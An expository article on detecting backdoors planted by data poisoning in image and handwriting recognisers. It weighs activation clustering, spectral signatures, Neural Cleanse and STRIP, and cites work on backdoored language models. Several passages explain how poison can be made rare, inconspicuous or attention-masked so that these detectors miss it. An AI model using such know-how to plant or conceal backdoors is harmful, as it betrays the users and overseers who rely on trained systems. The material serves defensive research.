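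The most reliable way to tell whether a cluster was poisoned was to remove it, train a new network on the remaining images, and use that network to classify the removed ones. The test divides the number of removed images classified as their label by the number classified as the most common other digit. This ratio was at most 0.01 for poisoned clusters and at least 6.49 for clean ones. It was low for poisoned clusters because the new network had never learned the backdoor and classified the marked digits by their strokes.

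The curator can then give the poisoned images their correct labels and continue training. This removed the backdoor from an MNIST network in 14 epochs, whereas training from scratch took 80.

The reclassification test works because the poison has false labels. Badruddoja, Allwza and Dantu planted a backdoor on MNIST without any, by adding white squares to the corners of twos and leaving the label as 2. The network then read sevens with the same squares as twos. If activation clustering isolated the marked twos, a new network trained without them would probably still read most of them as twos, and the test would pronounce the cluster clean. Comparing the clusters' sizes might still reveal it. (The study is *Evaluating and Defending Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, from 2025.)

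The test could also flag legitimate samples as poisoned. Many Europeans write a 7 with a bar through the stem. If nearly all the barred sevens in a corpus ended up in one cluster, a network trained without them might misclassify them, and the ratio could fall below 1. A milder version of this problem occurred with MNIST's clean fives. After Chen and colleagues removed one of the two clusters, the new network classified only 57% of the removed images as fives, but no single wrong digit was common enough for the test to flag the cluster.

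The clustering still worked when a class contained varied images. When Chen and colleagues merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with other digits, accuracy stayed at 99.9%. They suggest that the network's features didn't clearly separate these three digits because it never had to tell them apart, but that it had learned to distinguish them from the digits used as poison.

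### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every image a score instead of dividing each class in two. They also train a network on the suspect corpus and extract features, then calculate for each image *i* in a class

score<sub>*i*</sub> = ((*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *r̄*) · *v*)²

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of the image's features, *r̄* is the class average, and *v* is the direction in which the features of the class vary most.

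For example, a class might contain 95 clean images, whose features are centred on 0 with a variance of 1 in every direction, and five poisoned ones at a distance of 20 in one direction. The poison raises the variance in that direction to about 20, so *v* points in that direction. The class average moves to 1. A poisoned image then scores (20 − 1)² = 361, while a clean image at the centre scores (0 − 1)² = 1.

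The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned images a class might contain, and discards one and a half times that number from every class. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, adding 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 in one class. The filter discarded 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 were poisoned. In four of the eight attacks they highlight, it removed all 250. In the other four, it missed between 7 and 57. After retraining, the trigger worked less than one percentage point more often than in a network trained only on clean images, even where 57 poisoned images remained.

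The filter missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was weaker. The 57 missed images came from an attack that had worked on 74.2% of marked test images, while in the four attacks with no missed images, the trigger had worked at least 97.9% of the time. A network that relies heavily on the trigger gives marked images more distinctive features, which makes them easier to find.

### Rare or inconspicuous poison

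Both methods depend on how much of a class is poisoned. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the distance between the poisoned and clean centres, in units of the clean images' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. The poison then adds

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance of the class. If the clean images hardly vary in the direction of the poison, *v* points towards the poison only when this is greater than 1. K-means puts the poison in a cluster of its own only when that reduces the spread within clusters more than cutting the clean images in half, which for a bell curve requires about 0.64. Tran and colleagues prove that their scores separate nearly all the poison when Δ² is at least 6/ε. The table gives the distance needed in each case.

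| Poisoned share of the class | K-means isolates the poison | Poison determines *v* | The proof applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 8.0 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 32 | 77 |

Each tenfold drop in the poisoned share roughly triples the distance. These figures are only a guide. The proof's constant is not the best possible, and the compression step in activation clustering usually rescales the features, which helps if one of the ten numbers captures the trigger. Chen and colleagues did not test a share below 10%. In the earlier example of closed fours relabelled as nines, the 293 false labels would make up about 5% of the images labelled 9, and the 26 false labels for a rarer style would make up only 0.4%.

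Even a large number of poisoned images can go undetected if their features resemble those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on the hidden-trigger backdoor, whose poisoned images have no visible patch, with the class containing the 100 poisoned images already identified. The filter flagged 135 images, 15% of the class, but for most pairs of classes none of them were poisoned. Choosing the same number at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images. The poisoned images must therefore have been closer to the average, along *v*, than many clean images were.

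If a trigger is faint, the features of poisoned and clean images may also overlap. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as an example, although Tran and colleagues tested such triggers and removed most of the poisoned images.

The filter can also discard genuine handwriting. If 5% of the sevens in a corpus have a bar and the network computes distinctive features for them, *v* may point towards the barred sevens, and the filter would then discard those first.

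The survey describes a defence against the feature collisions of Shafahi and colleagues that compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If the target is a 7, most neighbours of a poison image labelled 1 are sevens, so the mismatch reveals the poison. This would not help if the poison surrounded the target so densely that most of the neighbours were poison too.

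### Searching a trained classifier for a trigger

A project that downloads a finished recogniser may have no corpus to search. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs only the trained classifier and some clean images. For each class, it searches for the smallest mark that makes the classifier assign clean images to that class. The mark consists of a mask *m*, which says how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern *p*, which says what to cover it with:

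marked image = (1 − *m*) × image + *m* × *p*

The search minimises the loss for the chosen class plus a penalty on the size of the mask. Without a backdoor, the mask has to cover much of the image to get most digits classified as a 1, but a tiny mask is enough if the classifier has learned to associate a corner pixel with that class.

Neural Cleanse then compares mask sizes across the classes and treats a mask more than two deviations below the median as a sign of a backdoor. A deviation here is the typical distance from the median, suitably scaled. If the median mask covers 58 pixels and the deviation is 10 pixels, a class with a 3-pixel mask lies 5.5 deviations below the median. The mask also shows roughly where the trigger is, so a curator can search the corpus for it.

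This search assumes that one mark makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer for images of every class. It can therefore miss an all-to-all backdoor, which has no single answer, and a single-target one, which affects images of only one digit. To find either, the search must test each pair of digits separately. But a small mark is not always evidence of a backdoor, because some digits differ only slightly. For example, closing the two gaps on the left of a 3 makes it an 8, so the classifier should change its answer.

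STRIP, also from 2019, checks images when users submit them. It blends the submitted image with several clean ones, one at a time, and records the classifier's predictions. An ordinary 7 blended with a 2, a 5 or a 0 should produce varying answers. If the image contains a trigger, the attacker's answer may persist through every blend. STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

entropy = −Σ *P*(*k*) × log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*k*)

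where *P*(*k*) is the probability of class *k*, and averages this over the blends. If the classifier spreads its probability evenly over four digits, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one digit 99% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is about 0.1 bits. The defender sets the alarm threshold from clean images, according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

An all-to-all backdoor can also evade STRIP, because the recogniser's prediction still depends on the strokes and changes when another image is blended in. A writing-style trigger can evade it too, since laying another digit over the image probably destroys the style.

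Badruddoja and colleagues remove marks without first detecting them. They apply two operations to each image before the classifier reads it. Erosion replaces each pixel with the darkest value in a small neighbourhood, which deletes small bright marks and thins the strokes. Dilation then uses the brightest value, which restores the strokes that have survived. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at about 90% even with 5,000 marked training images. (The abstract gives 96%, which is close to the F1 score in the results.)

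The filter also removed parts of digits written in thin strokes. It could do more damage to Arabic handwriting, because many Arabic letters differ only in the number or position of their dots, and a dot may be no larger than the attacker's mark.

### Adapting the methods to lines

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both start by grouping samples with the same label, which is possible for any task with a fixed set of labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies spectral signatures to software code, where backdoors worked every time with 1% of the training data poisoned. Lines of handwriting are harder to group this way because few share a transcription.

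A curator could group single characters instead. A CTC recogniser can align each transcription with its image, so the curator can collect the features of every image column matched to a "1". If someone had transcribed many sevens as ones, those sevens might form a separate cluster. For an encoder-decoder network, the curator could use the features from the step at which the decoder outputs the character, but these also depend on the preceding text. Letters change shape with their neighbours and their writer, so many clusters would probably have an innocent explanation. The alignment would also be least reliable where the transcription is wrong.

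A precise attack would poison too few samples for clustering to find. In the earlier example, an attacker changes one letter of a surname in 21 of IAM's lines. IAM's training lines contain about 275,000 letters, so if the false letter is an "a", the 21 poisoned samples join roughly 20,000 genuine ones. They would then make up 0.1% of the group, and k-means could isolate them only if they lay about 25 standard deviations from the genuine samples. Grouping by whole word doesn't help either, because the misspelled surname would form its own group, with no genuine samples for comparison.

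Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible outputs. A curator who worries only about amounts of money can manage the 90 ways one digit could be misread as another, but 80 characters give 6,320 such pairs, not counting insertions, deletions and whole words. The trigger could also sit next to any character in the line. In Arabic, the search would keep returning the script's own dots as triggers, because adding a dot often turns one letter into another.

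Blending two lines for STRIP would overlay one text on another. A recogniser might then output jumbled text whose length varies from blend to blend, so the defender would have to check whether one part of the text, such as an amount, appears in the output every time. Bold or widely spaced writing might also do so, even without a trigger.

Attention weights may also help detect triggers in recognisers with a decoder. When a transformer network processes a word or a part of an image, these weights determine how much each other part contributes. In a dissertation on backdoored language models, Lyu found that trigger words draw attention away from the words that matter for the answer, and built a detector on this effect. A second detector compares the models' output scores and works across several language tasks. A mark on a page might draw a decoder's attention in the same way, but the dissertation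 also describes a training method that increases attention to a trigger while keeping average attention patterns close to those of a clean model. An attacker who trains the recogniser could use this method to avoid simple attention checks.

### Telling a backdoor from a genuine feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature by looking at the data alone. A detector that receives only the corpus must return the same result for two identical corpora, even if someone poisoned only one of them.

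Many Europeans start a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like a 7 to most Americans. Suppose a corpus contains 200 such images labelled 1. They could be genuine 1s from European writers, or 7s that an attacker chose and relabelled. If the images are the same in both cases, no calculation on them can distinguish the two. A curator who knows where the writers grew up might be able to, but the images and labels don't include that information.

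Each detector relies on an assumption about how poison differs from ordinary data. Spectral signatures, for example, rely on poison lying in the direction in which the class varies most, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being unusually small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design poison that violates it, and the detector can also flag genuine data that happens to fit it.

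*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors in networks that nobody had poisoned. These are patterns that change a network's output much as a planted trigger would. When the researchers added images with these patterns to clean ones, activation clustering could not tell the mixed sets from the clean sets. Many clean sets even had higher silhouette scores, which should indicate poisoning.

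*Provably Effective Detection of Effective Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) claims that effective poisoning can always be detected. Tran and colleagues' results fit this claim, since their filter missed the most poison where the backdoor was weakest. The claim need not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because a definition of effective poisoning can supply the missing assumption about what clean data looks like. But for the 200 odd ones, such a test could at best show that the recogniser has learned an unusual rule, and someone would still have to check whether the rule is false.

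Once a curator has found some triggers, the rest may be easier to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker cannot make a backdoor's rule as hard for others to work out as a digital signature is to forge without the secret key, if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned samples. This is because the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples of inputs with and without the trigger can run the same procedure to produce a trigger detector. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and activates on 1% of ordinary inputs, this detector is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

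Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the models could learn the rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance, because the attacker couldn't plant it either. The proof does not cover poison whose inputs the attacker optimised using knowledge of the rule, so it may not apply to the feature collisions of Shafahi and colleagues.

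In the proof, the defender already knows which inputs contain the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues say the data alone cannot provide this information. In an archive, it might come from a transcriber's confession or a reader's complaint about a wrong amount. If the curator could then identify a few hundred lines with the same hidden mark, they could train a detector to search the rest of the corpus for it. They would need separate examples to detect a second attacker's mark.
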